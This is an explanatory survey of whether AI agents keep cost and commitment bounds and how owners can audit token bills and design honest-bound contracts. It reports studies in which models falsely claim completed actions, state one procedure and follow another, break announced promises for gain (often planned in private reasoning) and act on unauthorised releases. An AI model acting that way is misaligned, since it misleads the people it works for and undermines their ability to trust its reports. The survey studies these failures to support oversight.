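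*Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) treats exploration as a series of decisions in which each step has a cost, and studies it in three settings. Even in simple cases, the agents did not choose optimally, whether they were prompted or trained with reinforcement learning. The paper's method estimates the relevant probability separately, from the model's own confidence or with a trained predictor, and gives it to the agent, which then only has to reason about what to do. This gave better trade-offs between cost and performance than the baselines. The owner would still need a cap, because an agent can make every choice correctly and still spend $31 on a bug if investigating it keeps turning up questions worth answering.

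### Planning around expensive tools

*Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* (Liu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest comparison between asking an agent to stay within a limit and enforcing that limit. It used 765 tasks that require online tools, with about 20 tools available for each task and a random price between 5 and 50 for each tool. The budget was 50 per task, so one bad choice could use up all of it. An answer that went over budget counted as a failure.

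| Method | Limit | GPT-4.1 mini: within budget | GPT-4.1 mini: solved | GPT-5 nano: within budget | GPT-5 nano: solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No information about prices | none | 34.5% | 19.1% | 24.7% | 18.1% |
| Prices and spending shown | requested | 67.2% | 30.9% | 87.6% | 48.5% |
| Fixed quota of calls per tool | enforced | 100% | 46.4% | 100% | 57.7% |
| BATS | enforced | 100% | 53.0% | 100% | 52.8% |
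| INTENT | enforced | 100% | 63.8% | 100% | 76.0% |

GPT-4.1 mini was given the prices, its limit and, after every call, its spending so far, but it still exceeded the limit in 32.8% of tasks, often because it kept retrying tools that didn't work. GPT-5 nano, which reasons before it acts, exceeded the limit in 12.4%. Both are small models, and larger ones may stay within the limit more often.

INTENT, the team's own planning method, pauses each tool call the agent proposes and simulates the rest of the run, with a second model writing plausible tool results. The simulation assumes every call works, which reveals the plan the agent is following. INTENT then divides the price of each call by the predicted chance that the call gives the agent what it wants, because a call that works half the time takes two tries on average.

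Suppose the shop's agent has $9 left for paid data. It plans to search archived logs for $2, which works half the time, and then buy a payment record for $5, which works five times in six. The prices add up to $7, but INTENT divides each price by its chance of success and gets $4 + $6 = $10. Because this is over budget, INTENT rejects the plan and shows the agent which calls make it too expensive, so the agent can look for a cheaper one. The user can adjust how strict this test is.

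This estimate is an average, so it can't guarantee that spending stays within the limit. The guarantee comes from checking each call's price against the money left, which is easy here because the prices are fixed. The other enforced methods in the table also stayed within budget every time, but INTENT's planning let it solve more tasks for the same money.

The budget of 50 covered only tool fees, not the tokens used by INTENT's simulations. Agents with INTENT used about three times as many tokens as agents that only saw prices and spending. The second model also has to learn from records of earlier tool use, and it needs a few thousand of them for good results. If the shop's agent mostly pays for tokens and rarely for outside data, planning like this could cost the owner more than the bad purchases it prevents.

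## Do agents keep the commitments they state?

Suppose the shop's agent says, "I'll fix the discount bug for at most $10, and I'll tell you when I've spent $7.50." It then spends $13 and never sends the warning. The extra $3 may be an honest forecasting error, since agents tend to underestimate their token use, but that wouldn't explain the missing warning. Perhaps the agent couldn't see its own spending, or could have checked but didn't. It may also have gained something by staying silent, for example if its instructions rewarded it for finishing. Researchers have studied each of these failures, though mostly with promises about things other than money.

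### What a commitment consists of

*An ontology for commitments in multiagent systems* (Singh, 1999) describes a commitment as a relation with four parts: a debtor, a creditor, a condition the debtor commits to bring about, and a group to which both belong, whose rules apply and which can settle their disputes. Singh left out time to keep the theory simple. Later versions added deadlines and a condition that triggers the commitment. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses six parts, which fit a cost bound well.

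| Part | In the shop's case |
|---|---|
| Debtor | The agent, or the company that sells its work |
| Creditor | The owner |
| Trigger | She approves the task and gives access to the code |
| Action | Two discount codes give the right total, and the bill is at most $10 |
| Time window | By Thursday at 6 p.m. |
| Release | Only the owner, or somebody she names, can waive or change the terms |

Whether stating "$10" commits an agent to anything depends on convention. In Singh's *Commitments in multiagent systems*, a merchant's price quote normally commits the merchant to sell at that price, but a broker's quote for a stock is only information. The essay also distinguishes practical commitments, to bring something about, from dialectical commitments, to the truth of a claim. A cap and a completion bound are practical commitments. "Nine in ten bugs like this cost under $10" is a dialectical one,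 because evidence can refute it but the agent has nothing to carry out.

A commitment can go unfulfilled without being broken. *A First-Order Formalization of Commitments and Goals for Planning* lists four ways a commitment can end: satisfied, violated, expired or terminated. If the owner never approves the task, the agent's promise expires. If she withdraws the task after the agent has spent $4, she terminates the promise. But if the agent gives up after spending $4 with the checkout still wrong, it has violated the promise, even though it spent well under $10.

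### Promises that nothing can carry out

A chatbot that runs only when the user writes to it can't keep the promise "I will remind you tomorrow". Tang's team calls this an empty commitment, because none of the agent's tools can carry it out. Anyone who knows the agent's tools can identify an empty commitment from the reply alone.

The team wrote or collected 293 requests that invite such promises, such as asking the agent to send a reminder, call back or remember something for next time. They gave the requests to agents in five setups. One had no tools, and one had only basic tools such as a clock and a calculator. The other three added a scheduler, a memory or a way to pass work to human staff. A reply failed if the agent made an empty promise, claimed an action that never happened, or promised something feasible without calling the tool needed to do it.

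Four open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters failed in 45.9% of replies when they had no tools and no description of what they could do between messages. Most of these failures were empty promises, but in 8.7% of replies the model claimed to have acted, as in "Done! I've set a reminder". The frontier model GPT-6.1 Sol failed less often, in 4.4% of replies, mostly because it admitted what it couldn't do.

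The 45.9% figure probably overstates the failure rate in ordinary use. The team wrote just over half of the requests from templates, and about one reply in four failed on the requests taken from real collections. The automatic checker also flagged some harmless replies, and after allowing for these, the team puts the rate at 31.5% or more on the full set. GPT-6.1 Sol's figure has another weakness because the same model served as the judge.

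Tang and colleagues tried three fixes on the open models. The table shows the changes in percentage points. The last column shows refusals of requests the agent could have served.

| Fix | Failures with no tools | Failures with a scheduler | Needless refusals with a scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|
| State what the agent can do between messages | −20.9 | −0.1 | +1.9 |
| Also tell it to call the right tool or say no | −40.6 | −4.4 | +8.8 |
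| Check each reply and rewrite the bad ones | −42.5 | −12.5 | +0.8 |

Stating the facts helped only where the agent could not act. The stricter instruction made models refuse to set reminders even when they could. Rewriting the reply to remove the promise worked best, although needless refusals rose by 5.0 points in the setup with a memory. The user then gets an honest answer but still no reminder.

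No one in this study promised a limit on cost, and the team's definition of a feasible promise would have to change to cover one. The team counts a promise as feasible if at least one course of action would keep it. "I'll spend at most $10" always passes that test, because the agent could stop at once. "I'll fix it for at most $10" passes if a single lucky run would keep it. An owner needs a stricter definition, under which the agent or its harness can keep the promise however the task turns out.

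Their idea of an "anchored" promise applies more directly. A promise is anchored if, in the same turn, the agent calls the tool that puts it into effect. If the shop's agent can set its own limit in the harness, it should do so in the reply that promises "$10". If the log contains no such call and nobody else has set a limit, the owner knows before work starts that nothing enforces the promise.

### Promises that agents could have kept

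*The Compliance Gap* (Shin, 2026) studied agents that agree to work one way and then work another. In the main experiment, six models checked 50 files, which they could open one at a time or process all together with a batch tool. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4, Mistral Small 24B, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all of which now have successors.

In 60 sessions with the default wording, no model opened the files individually. Claude Sonnet 4 said it would in all ten of its sessions, but used the batch tool every time. Shin reports the default wording only as "check these files", so it isn't clear that the other models were disobeying an instruction. The sessions with the wording "do NOT batch read" are better evidence. In those, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o-mini opened every file individually, while GPT-4o opened none individually. The average rate of individual opening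 across the six models was 66%.

Compliance also varied with the kind of instruction. Models followed an instruction to record a reason for each decision 97% of the time, but followed an instruction to mask personal data before analysing it only 4% of the time. That task had no batch tool, so the temptation to take a shortcut can't fully explain why models didn't comply. Shin argues that training rewards the text people read and ignores the steps behind it. This fits the pattern, but the experiments did not vary how developers had trained the six models.

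Two remedies worked well. When Shin removed the batch tool, individual reading rose from 0% to 74.7% on average across three models. A single corrective message fixed all 30 sessions where he tried it.

Reading the agent's own account was a poor way to catch the problem. Nine people saw only what the models wrote, and by majority vote they recognised none of the 15 sessions in which the model had complied. Models acting as judges were right 40% to 53% of the time, compared with about 33% for guessing. Scoring from the log of tool calls was at least 95% accurate. Shin also offers a proof that no reader can reliably detect the gap from the text alone, but it assumes that any part of the behaviour that can't be predicted from the text is statistically independent of it. That is close to assuming the conclusion, and the model judges did beat chance.

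The shop's agent could, in the same way, promise to save money by running only the checkout tests, then run the full suite after every edit. Its final message may still describe a careful, economical repair. The owner would find out from the log, or could prevent this by giving the agent only the checkout tests. The $7.50 warning is even easier to guarantee, because the harness can send it.

### Promises broken for gain

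Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, had nine models play six standard economics games in groups of three to five. In one game, each player has five tokens and chooses how many to put into a pool, which is multiplied by 1.5 and divided equally. If three players all keep a promise to put in everything, each ends up with 7.5 tokens. If one of them secretly puts in nothing, that player ends up with 10 and the other two with 5 each.

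Each model received its own public announcement and those of the others, then chose its real action. Across all games, the models broke their announcements 56.6% of the time, with rates from 29.4% for Qwen3-30B to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash. When breaking an announcement would benefit a model without hurting the group, the model broke it 72.9% of the time. The rate was 38.4% when breaking it would benefit the model but hurt the group. In another model's review of the reasoning behind 20,428 broken promises, most of the nine models usually showed little or no recognition that a promise was involved.

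The owner can't infer from these rates how often an agent will break a cost bound. The researchers chose the announcements, so the models hadn't made the promises they broke. Each model was also told to maximise its payout and faced no penalty for breaking a promise, so departing from the announcement was often the best move. By contrast, an owner sees the bill and can hire another agent next time if this one exceeds its bound. Every departure also counts as a broken promise in the games, but an agent that promises "at most $10" and charges $6 has kept its promise.

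The games do show that a stated promise doesn't reliably restrain these models when their instructions reward something else. That matters if the company selling the agent has told it to maximise revenue or complete as many tasks as possible, because the agent's owner may never see those instructions.

In a less artificial follow-up, *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), groups of five agents made their own announcements and played ten rounds, seeing the results after each. The agents ran on GPT-5.2, Llama-4-Maverick and Claude Opus 4.6, and broke between 0% and 98.6% of their announcements, depending on the game and the model. In the games where agents broke announcements most often, over 90% of the breaks already appeared in the agent's private plan for the round.

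Playing repeated rounds reduced broken commitments in some games. In one where diners split a restaurant bill, Claude Opus 4.6 broke every announcement in the first round and 6% in the second, then settled between 12% and 28%. GPT-5.2 broke at least 90% in every round of the same game. Llama also broke nearly all of its announcements, but it did so by announcing the expensive dish and ordering the cheap one, which left everybody better off. So an agent's record of keeping promises in one kind of work may be a poor guide to what it will do in another, and a broken promise doesn't always cost somebody money.

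### Who may raise the bound

After spending $8.20, the shop's agent finds that the fault is in the rounding code and that $10 won't be enough. To raise the bound to $16, somebody has to release the agent from the old promise, and the agent has to make a new one. Singh distinguishes release, which only the creditor or the group can grant, from cancellation, in which the debtor (here, the agent) withdraws subject to the group's rules. An agent that simply announces "$16" has cancelled its promise. Similarly, only the government can raise the estimate under the Limitation of Cost clause.

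It is harder to judge whether an agent has kept a commitment when several people talk to it. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2026) says that a person has "standing" to release a promise if the agent made it to them, if the person who received the promise named them to decide, or if the operator's policy allows it. Seniority alone gives no standing. If the agent promised the owner a $10 limit and her marketing manager writes "Spend whatever it takes, the sale is on Friday", the limit remains $10.

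The team tested whether six models keep their commitments in 1,440 scripted episodes in a company chat. In each episode, the agent had promised one person to do something once a condition was met, such as booking a room when the agenda was final. In most episodes, somebody then tried to cancel the task. Without a written policy, Qwen3.8-27B dropped the promise in 89% of runs when another colleague directly told it to, and GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 83%. Both obeyed a manager even more often. The smaller Qwen3.5-9B tended to make the opposite mistake. When the person it had promised cancelled the task, it still carried it out in 69% of runs, often after acknowledging the cancellation a few messages earlier.

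In the case most like an unauthorised increase, the person who had asked for the task cancelled it, and a colleague then wrote "go ahead with it after all". Five of the six models went ahead in 67% to 100% of runs, while GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 8%. If these results carry over from bookings to budgets, most of the models would usually keep spending when the owner had told them to stop at $10 and a colleague then told them to carry on.

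When given a paragraph of policy stating who may cancel a commitment, the larger models mostly stopped obeying the wrong person, but the smaller ones still lost track of cancellations. Wei and colleagues then gave five of the models a ledger in which to record each promise and any change to it. The ledger alone made matters worse in one respect, because the models recorded 42% to 85% of unauthorised messages as valid releases. Adding the ledger to the policy raised the share of fully correct episodes from 49% to 83% for gpt-6-luna, but only from 35% to 40% for Llama-3.1-8B.

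The owner doesn't have to rely on the model's judgment to limit spending, because the harness can enforce the limit and accept changes only from her account. A colleague's message can then at most prompt the agent to ask her for a change. She should also keep a record of the old terms. *A Responsibility-Centered Coordination Mechanism for Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes records that give each delegated task an identifier and each set of terms a version. The shop's record might read "version 1, $10, agreed" and "version 2, $16, proposed with $8.20 spent". The agent is still bound by version 1 until she agrees to version 2.

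### Testing an agent on its own number

Few published tests require an agent to keep to a cost or time that it chose. Bai's and Lin's teams asked agents only for non-binding estimates, and in AgentTime the researchers set the times. The closest example is *SelfBudgeter* (2025), a training method in which a model states how many tokens its answer will take before writing it. The reward encourages the model to keep to that number and to be correct and brief. But the method covers single answers to reasoning problems, where the model controls nearly everything that affects the length and no unexpected tool result can change it partway through.

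A test with whole tasks has to separate the limit an agent promises to keep from the limit that is enforced. In *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026), agents built circuit simulations under a limit on output tokens. On two of the tasks, they passed one run in eight with a limit of 115,000. When the researchers let the agents use 230,000 but left "115,000" in the instructions, they passed four out of four, so the enforced limit determined the result.

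An agent that promises to spend at most $10 can't break that promise if a cap stops it at $10. A tester should therefore set the enforced limit well above the promised one, perhaps at $30, and see where the agent stops. An agent that can't see its spending might break its promise because it doesn't know how much it has spent. In the same study, showing agents their remaining budget cut the runs that hit the limit from 10 of 24 to 2 of 16.

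| What to record | Where to get it |
|---|---|
| The promise, with everything it covers | A dated copy from before the run, which the agent can't edit |
| The enforced limit, and what the agent could see of its spending | The harness settings |
| Actual cost and time | The harness's meter and the final bills, including charges that arrive late |
| Whether the work is finished, and how good it is | Tests that the agent did not write |
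| Each warning, with the amount spent at that moment | The message log |
| Each change to the promise, with who proposed it and who agreed | The record of versions |

The tester needs all of these because each is easy to satisfy alone. For example, suppose two hypothetical agents are offered 20 of the shop's bugs. Agent A accepts only the eight that look easy and promises to spend at most $50 on each. Agent B accepts all 20 and promises to fix each for at most $10. It fixes 14 within that limit, at an average of $6 each. On two more, it warns the owner after spending $7 on each, she agrees to raise the limit to $15 per bug, and it fixes them for $14 each. It gives up on the last four after spending $10 on each.

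| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Original promises kept | 8 of 8 | 14 of 20 |
| Bugs fixed | 6 | 16 |
| Bugs fixed for at most $10 | 6 | 14 |
| Total spent | $30 | $152 |
| Value to the owner at $40 per fix, less spending | $210 | $488 |

B is worth more than twice as much to the owner as A, but ranking them by the share of promises kept puts A first, with 100% against B's 70%. A kept all its promises because it made few. It did not promise to fix the bug, and it chose a limit it would never reach.

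Real tests show similar reversals. In the tests of agents on chip-design tasks in *GateTruth* (2026), Llama 4 Maverick used almost no tokens, time or tool calls and met none of its eight objectives, apparently because it gave up early. It could easily have kept any promise to limit its use of them. *NeuroState-Bench* (2026) scored agents separately on whether they stayed consistent with the commitments a task required and whether they reached the right result, and the two scores ranked the agents differently.

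The owner can remove most of A's advantage by choosing the promise herself. If she asks both agents to promise "fixed for at most $10" and counts every bug she offers, including those an agent declines, A scores 6 of 20 and B scores 14 of 20.

B's two renegotiated bugs should be recorded separately from kept and broken commitments. Counting them as broken would penalize B for asking early, when the owner could still have given the bug to a programmer. But if renegotiated bugs counted as kept, the record would reward an agent that always quotes $10 and then asks for another $5 after spending $9.90, when the checkout is half rewritten and the owner would feel obliged to agree. The record should therefore show how much the agent had spent when it asked, and how often it asks.

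## How can a principal check a bound and reward an honest one?

The owner can judge an agent's bounds only from a complete record. Suppose a company sells her 50 bug fixes, each with a 90% bound, and nine of the runs exceed their bounds, an overrun rate of 18%. If the company leaves out five of the nine because "the server was unstable that day", the record shows four overruns in 45 runs, or 9%, and the bounds look fine. If every run is numbered when it starts, she can see that some are missing. The record should also include runs that were stopped before reaching their bounds, in a separate column, because nobody knows whether they would have overrun.

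As in any test of an agent's promises, the principal also needs a copy of each bound saved before the run, tests that the agent did not write, and a cost log that the agent can't edit.

For model tokens, that log usually copies a count that the provider returns with each reply. The harness can stop the agent from altering the count, but it can't verify that the provider counted correctly.

### Tokens that only the provider can count

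The owner has the prompts and the visible replies, so she can recount those tokens at least roughly, but she can't recount hidden reasoning. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, customers pay for all the reasoning a Claude model writes but receive at most a summary, so the billed output tokens don't match the text they see. OpenAI also bills hidden reasoning as output, from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens per reply. Its customers see the count and can get a summary, but not the reasoning itself. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports that hidden reasoning makes up over 90% of the tokens in many leading models.

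Both companies let customers limit the length of a reply, and both limits include the hidden reasoning. The owner can therefore calculate the most a correct bill should charge for one reply by multiplying the limit by the price, even though she can't see the reasoning she is paying for.

In July 2026, a developer who runs chess games between language models reported charges far above that maximum in *Gpt-5.6*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum. One call with a limit of 128,000 tokens returned a single four-character move. Its usage data listed 21,064 reasoning tokens but 466,818 output tokens, and the developer was billed for the larger number. By the developer's calculation, two days of output that should have cost about $36 cost about $320. Another user reproduced the pattern with a run that stopped at its limit of 16,384 tokens but was recorded as using 273,250. OpenAI's support staff passed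 the reports to a specialised team and later mentioned "some improvements", but by early August the thread contained no confirmation of a billing error. In a separate report, *GPT-5.6 charged me way beyond max possible tokens*, a user described a $250 charge for 16 million output tokens on one query with the same 128,000-token limit.

The developer found the discrepancy without seeing any of the reasoning. Two token counts in the same reply differed, and the call's duration showed which was more plausible. The worst call took 226 seconds, so the larger count would have required about 2,000 tokens a second. The reasoning counts implied 60 to 92 tokens a second across all of the developer's calls to these models. The shop's harness could make the same comparisons automatically, which would catch gross errors but not a provider that added 10% to every reply.

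A provider's spending cap can also fail when the bill is wrong. An update in *Sudden Cost Spike with gemini-3-flash-preview Despite Decreased Usage (April 2026)* (2026), a thread on Google's developer forum, lists the failure of billing caps to stop overcharges as still under investigation.

### Auditing a token bill

A provider can overstate its token count and still stay within the bound. If the shop's agent quotes an upper bound of $10 and a fix uses $4 of tokens, a dishonest provider could bill $9.90. The owner therefore has to check the bill's accuracy separately from how often bills stay within their bounds.

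A provider can overcharge even for visible text, because the same text can split into tokens in several ways. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model writes "Damascus" as two tokens and the provider reports four. The paper proves that, among prices that add up token by token, only a price based on the characters in the text removes the incentive to misreport. The provider's profit margin would then vary from reply to reply. Charging by the character wouldn't prevent overcharging for hidden reasoning, though, because the owner can't count those characters either.

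*Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2025) presents a test for whether a service that charges by the token overstates the token count of visible text. The auditor estimates how many tokens the model would use on average to write the text it returned, then compares this with the reported count. In simulations, the test needed no more than about 70 replies to catch providers that added up to about three tokens per reply.

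*CoIn* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to audit hidden reasoning. The provider converts each hidden token into an embedding (a list of numbers that represents its meaning) and computes a hash (a digital fingerprint) of each embedding. It combines the hashes in pairs, repeats this with the results until one hash remains, and sends that hash to the auditor. The auditor later asks for a random sample of the embeddings and recomputes the final hash. A mismatch shows that the provider changed something after sending the original hash.

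A provider could still have added meaningless tokens from the start, so CoIn uses two small neural networks to check whether the sampled tokens fit the surrounding text and whether that text fits the answer. CoIn detected up to 94.7% of inflated counts, but 40.1% when only 10% of the tokens were fake.

Wang and colleagues instead trained a model, PALACE, to predict the number of hidden reasoning tokens from the prompt and the answer. In one test, 64% of its predictions came within 33% of the true count. Such predictions are too imprecise to settle a dispute about one call, though their errors can partly cancel over many calls.

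However, *Token Inflation* (Hoque, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that a dishonest provider can over-report and still pass all three of these audits, because it controls the evidence they examine. The paper concludes that an audit needs evidence from a source the provider doesn't control, such as secure hardware, a cryptographic proof of the computation, or a third party that reruns it.

*Where Did My Tokens Go?* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) presents TokenProv, which uses the first two. TokenProv also covers brokers, companies that pass a customer's calls on to providers. Suppose the shop's agent makes two calls through a broker, which bills the first call twice and omits the second. Each receipt is genuine and the total adds up, so checking the receipts one at a time doesn't expose the double billing.

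Under TokenProv, the owner signs an authorisation with a budget. The harness, broker and provider then sign each call as it passes between them, and the provider signs a receipt for it. An auditor matches every accepted call to exactly one receipt and recalculates the bill. In tests, the auditor rejected all 1,600 attempted frauds that had valid signatures, and the system added 54 to 66 milliseconds of processing per request.

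A signed receipt shows what the provider charged for, but not that it measured usage correctly. To show that, the provider has to run the model on hardware that certifies which software is running, or prove cryptographically that the computation used the stated tokens. It can postpone the cryptographic proof until somebody asks for an audit if the receipt includes a commitment to the underlying data.

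A provider can also count correctly but make the model write more than it needs to. *The More It Says, the More You Pay* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests for this by sending each question twice, once unchanged and once with an instruction that lengthens the answer. The instruction has much less effect on a service that already lengthens its answers. On four open models, the test detected 85.1% of cases on average and flagged under 2% of honest services.

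When Chen and colleagues tried the method on 15 commercial services, it flagged seven. At a false alarm rate of 2%, 15 honest services would produce less than one flag on average, though commercial services may behave differently from the test models. Their definition also covers undisclosed lengthening that a provider considers an improvement.

| Method | What a good result supports | What it relies on |
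|---|---|---|
| Test of expected length | The reported count fits the visible text | Access to the model's next-token probabilities |
| CoIn | The provider submitted that many tokens, and they look relevant | A trusted auditor, and reasoning data from the provider |
| PALACE | The count is plausible for this question and answer | Training data from the provider |
| TokenProv | Each recorded call appears on the bill once, at the right price | Signed records, plus secure hardware or proofs for the token count |
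| Lengthening test | The service doesn't seem to stretch its answers | Enough questions, and no special treatment of test traffic |

None of these methods can show that the agent needed the calls it made. As Du and colleagues point out, a correct bill may include redundant calls. If the shop's agent reads the same file 12 times, the owner can learn this from the agent's log but not from a correct bill.

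### Testing coverage

Once the owner trusts the costs in her record, she can test whether the bounds hold as often as the company promised. If each bound has a 10% chance of failing and the 50 runs are independent, she should expect five overruns. Under the binomial distribution, the chance of nine or more is 5.8%, and the chance of ten or more is 2.5%. Nine overruns are therefore suspicious, but about one honest record in 17 would have at least that many.

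She has to decide in advance how many overruns will count as evidence against the company. The table shows how often two possible rules would lead to a complaint.

| She complains at | If the true rate is 10% | If it is 20% | If it is 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 or more overruns | 5.8% | 69% | 98% |
| 10 or more overruns | 2.5% | 56% | 96% |

Under the stricter rule, bounds that fail twice as often as promised would still draw no complaint 44% of the time, so 50 runs without a complaint are only weak evidence that the bounds are good.

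To show that the overrun rate is below 10%, she assumes it is at least 10% and calculates how likely such a good record would then be. With no overruns in 29 runs, that probability is at most 0.9²⁹, or 4.7%, so she can reject the assumption at 95% confidence. She needs 46 runs to allow for one overrun and 61 to allow for two.

An agent whose bounds fail exactly 10% of the time meets its promise of 90% coverage but would pass the 29-run test only 4.7% of the time. An agent whose bounds fail 5% of the time would pass only 23% of the time. A company that needs to prove 90% coverage from a short record therefore has to quote bounds with coverage well above 90%, which gives the owner looser bounds.

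These calculations assume that each run overruns independently of the others. If 20 of the 50 bugs lie in the same badly written part of the checkout, they may all overrun for the same reason, and ten overruns would then be less surprising than the binomial distribution implies. A failed test also doesn't prove dishonesty, because a bound correctly calculated from a short record can be too low by chance.

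### Checking after every run

The owner will probably look at the record before 50 runs are complete. Suppose she applies an ordinary 5% test after every run and complains the first time the result is significant. An agent whose bounds fail exactly 10% of the time then has about a 13% chance of receiving a complaint within 50 runs, compared with 2.5% if she tests once at the end. If she keeps testing indefinitely, she is certain to complain eventually, because each new run is another chance for bad luck to produce a significant result.

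A test based on betting avoids this. The owner starts with $1 of play money and bets against the bounds. Each overrun doubles her money, and each run that stays within its bound costs her a ninth of it. If the bounds fail exactly 10% of the time, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 8/9 = 1, so her money doesn't grow on average. If they fail less often, it shrinks. As a formula,

*Mᵢ* = *Mᵢ*₋₁ × (1 + λ(*eᵢ* − α)),

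where *Mᵢ* is her money after run *i*, *eᵢ* is 1 for an overrun and 0 otherwise, α is the promised failure rate and λ is the size of the bet. Here, α is 0.10 and λ is 10/9.

She complains if her money ever reaches $20. If the bounds are as good as promised, the chance of this is at most 5%, however often she checks her total. To see why, suppose she stops playing as soon as she has $20. The odds are never in her favour, so her average result can't exceed the $1 she started with. If she reached $20 more than 5% of the time, that alone would bring the average above $1.

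Being able to look at any time requires only slightly more evidence here. After 50 runs, she needs 11 overruns to have $20, compared with ten in the fixed test. She will typically need about 70 runs to reach $20 if the true failure rate is 20%, and about 25 if it is 30%.

The proof requires the chance of an overrun to be at most 10% on every run, given what happened before it, but the runs don't have to be independent. The owner must also choose each bet before she knows the result of that run, though she can change the size of her bets based on earlier runs.

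She can also bet in favour of the bounds, to show that the failure rate is below 10%. If each success increases her money by one eighteenth and each overrun halves it, she reaches $20 after 56 successes in a row. If she bet everything each time, she would reach $20 after 29, the same number as in the fixed test, but a single overrun would leave her with nothing.

Artola Velasco and colleagues' test for visible text uses the same formula but replaces *eᵢ* − α with the difference between reported and expected tokens. Each audit lasted up to 100 replies. In 150 simulated audits of an honest provider for each of three models, the evidence never reached the threshold.

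### A charge that rewards an honest bound

A company can pass any of these coverage tests by quoting $1,000 for every bug. To discourage this, the owner can agree with it on a charge that rises with the bound:

charge = *U* + (1/α) × max(*T* − *U*, 0),

where *U* is the bound and *T* is the actual cost. The company pays this charge, perhaps as a deduction from its fee. With α = 0.10, it pays a dollar for each dollar of the bound and ten dollars for each dollar of overrun.

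The company can minimise its average charge by quoting the bound that fails 10% of the time. Raising the bound by one cent always adds one cent to the charge, but it saves ten cents whenever the cost exceeds the bound, so the two effects balance when the chance of an overrun is 10%. If the chance is 15%, the average saving is 1.5 cents, so the company should raise the bound. If the chance is 5%, the average saving is only half a cent, so it should lower the bound.

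In general, the average charge changes at a rate of 1 − P(*T* > *U*)/α as the bound rises. The rate is zero when P(*T* > *U*) = α, so *U* is then the (1 − α) quantile of the cost. If the next bug is equally likely to cost any of the amounts in the shop's record of 19 bugs, the average charges are as follows.

| Bound quoted for every bug | Share of bugs that overrun | Average charge |
|---|---|---|
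| $5 | 37% | $29.21 |
| $9 | 11% | $23.21 |
| $14 | 5% | $22.95 |
| $20 | 5% | $25.79 |
| $31 | 0% | $31.00 |

The average charge is lowest for a quote of $14, which is also the 90% bound from the rank rule. The charge also rewards useful forecasts. If the company can tell bug types apart and quotes $6 for display bugs and $31 for checkout bugs, its average charge falls to $15.21. A coverage test would not reward this, even though it helps the owner, who can reserve much less for most bugs.

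Multiplying the whole charge by a constant doesn't change the best bound. The owner could divide it by ten, so the company pays ten cents for each dollar of the bound and a dollar for each dollar of overrun. At a bound of $14, the average charge is $2.30. With a fee of $10 per bug and an average token cost of $6.37, the company keeps $1.33 per bug on average.

The scaled charge closely resembles the penalty that quantile regression uses to train a predictor. But that penalty would make a bad contract, because it also charges ten cents for each dollar by which the cost falls below the bound. A company that quoted $14 and fixed the bug for $4 would pay a $1 penalty for the unused $10. It could avoid the penalty by wasting the $10, and would lose nothing if it could bill the owner for the waste. Under the scaled charge, the company would owe the same amount whether the fix cost $4 or $14.

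*The New Soviet Incentive Model* (Weitzman, 1976) analyses a similar scheme that Soviet planners used for production targets in the 1970s. If a factory's bonus depends only on meeting its target, the manager has a reason to understate what the factory can produce, just as an agent has a reason to overstate its costs. Under the new scheme, the manager earned a bonus for each unit added to the proposed target, a smaller bonus for each unit produced above it, and a larger penalty for each unit below it. If these rates are 2 roubles, 1 rouble and 11 roubles, for example, the manager does best by choosing a target that the factory has a 10% chance of missing.

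Such schemes work less well when the same parties deal repeatedly. If the owner lowers next month's fee because this month's bugs cost little to fix, the company has a reason to keep its costs up. Economists call this the ratchet effect. The owner can reduce it by fixing the fee for a longer period. The proof also assumes that the company cares only about its average charge, so a company that fears large losses may quote more than the 90% bound.

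### When the agent can change the cost

The charge rewards an honest bound only if the company can't influence the actual cost in ways that hurt the owner. An agent can keep the actual cost down by stopping early. Suppose it has quoted $14, has spent exactly that, and needs another $3 to finish. Finishing would add $30 to the full charge. If the company's fee for a successful fix is $10, the company will prefer that the agent stop and leave the checkout broken.

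Under the scaled charge, finishing costs $3 in charges and $3 in tokens, less than the $10 fee, so the company has a reason to continue. The two versions reward the same bound when the cost is outside the company's control, but the steeper one makes giving up more attractive.

The owner can remove most of the advantage of giving up by counting everything it takes to get a working fix, including a programmer who finishes what the agent leaves undone. If the programmer costs $40, the total for an agent that stops at $14 is $54. Its overrun is $40, compared with $3 if it had finished.

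But a bound on this total has to be much higher. In the earlier example, the agent failed to fix five of the 19 bugs. Adding $40 to the cost of each of those five raises the 90% bound from $14 to $54. If the owner needs the checkout to work, $54 is more useful to her than $14 because it includes what she will pay when the agent fails.

An agent can also save money by doing worse work. It could skip the gift-card tests, or make the checkout reject the second discount code and call the bug fixed. The owner should keep some of her tests hidden from the agent. She could also hold back part of the fee for a month in case customers find faults that no test covered. A company might save money by using a cheaper model than the one it advertised. Artola Velasco and colleagues discuss a proposal by Saig and colleagues to deter this by making payment depend on performance.

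A company can also look good by accepting only easy tasks, like the agent that took eight of the shop's 20 bugs. The owner should choose which bugs the agent gets, or charge for each one it declines.

### Fixed prices, reimbursed costs and menus

The simplest way to make a company care about costs is to pay it a fixed price. It then keeps whatever it saves, and the owner's bill can't exceed the price. A company that fixes many bugs can charge much less than the bound for a single bug, because cheap bugs offset expensive ones. The shop's 19 bugs cost $6.37 each on average, so a company that wants $1 of profit per bug could charge $7.37, about half the 90% bound.

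That price depends on the company accepting every bug. If it can inspect bugs before accepting them, it will turn down checkout bugs, which cost $11.43 on average. The owner could also misuse the contract by giving the display bugs to somebody cheaper and sending the company only checkout bugs, on which it would lose $4.06 each on average.

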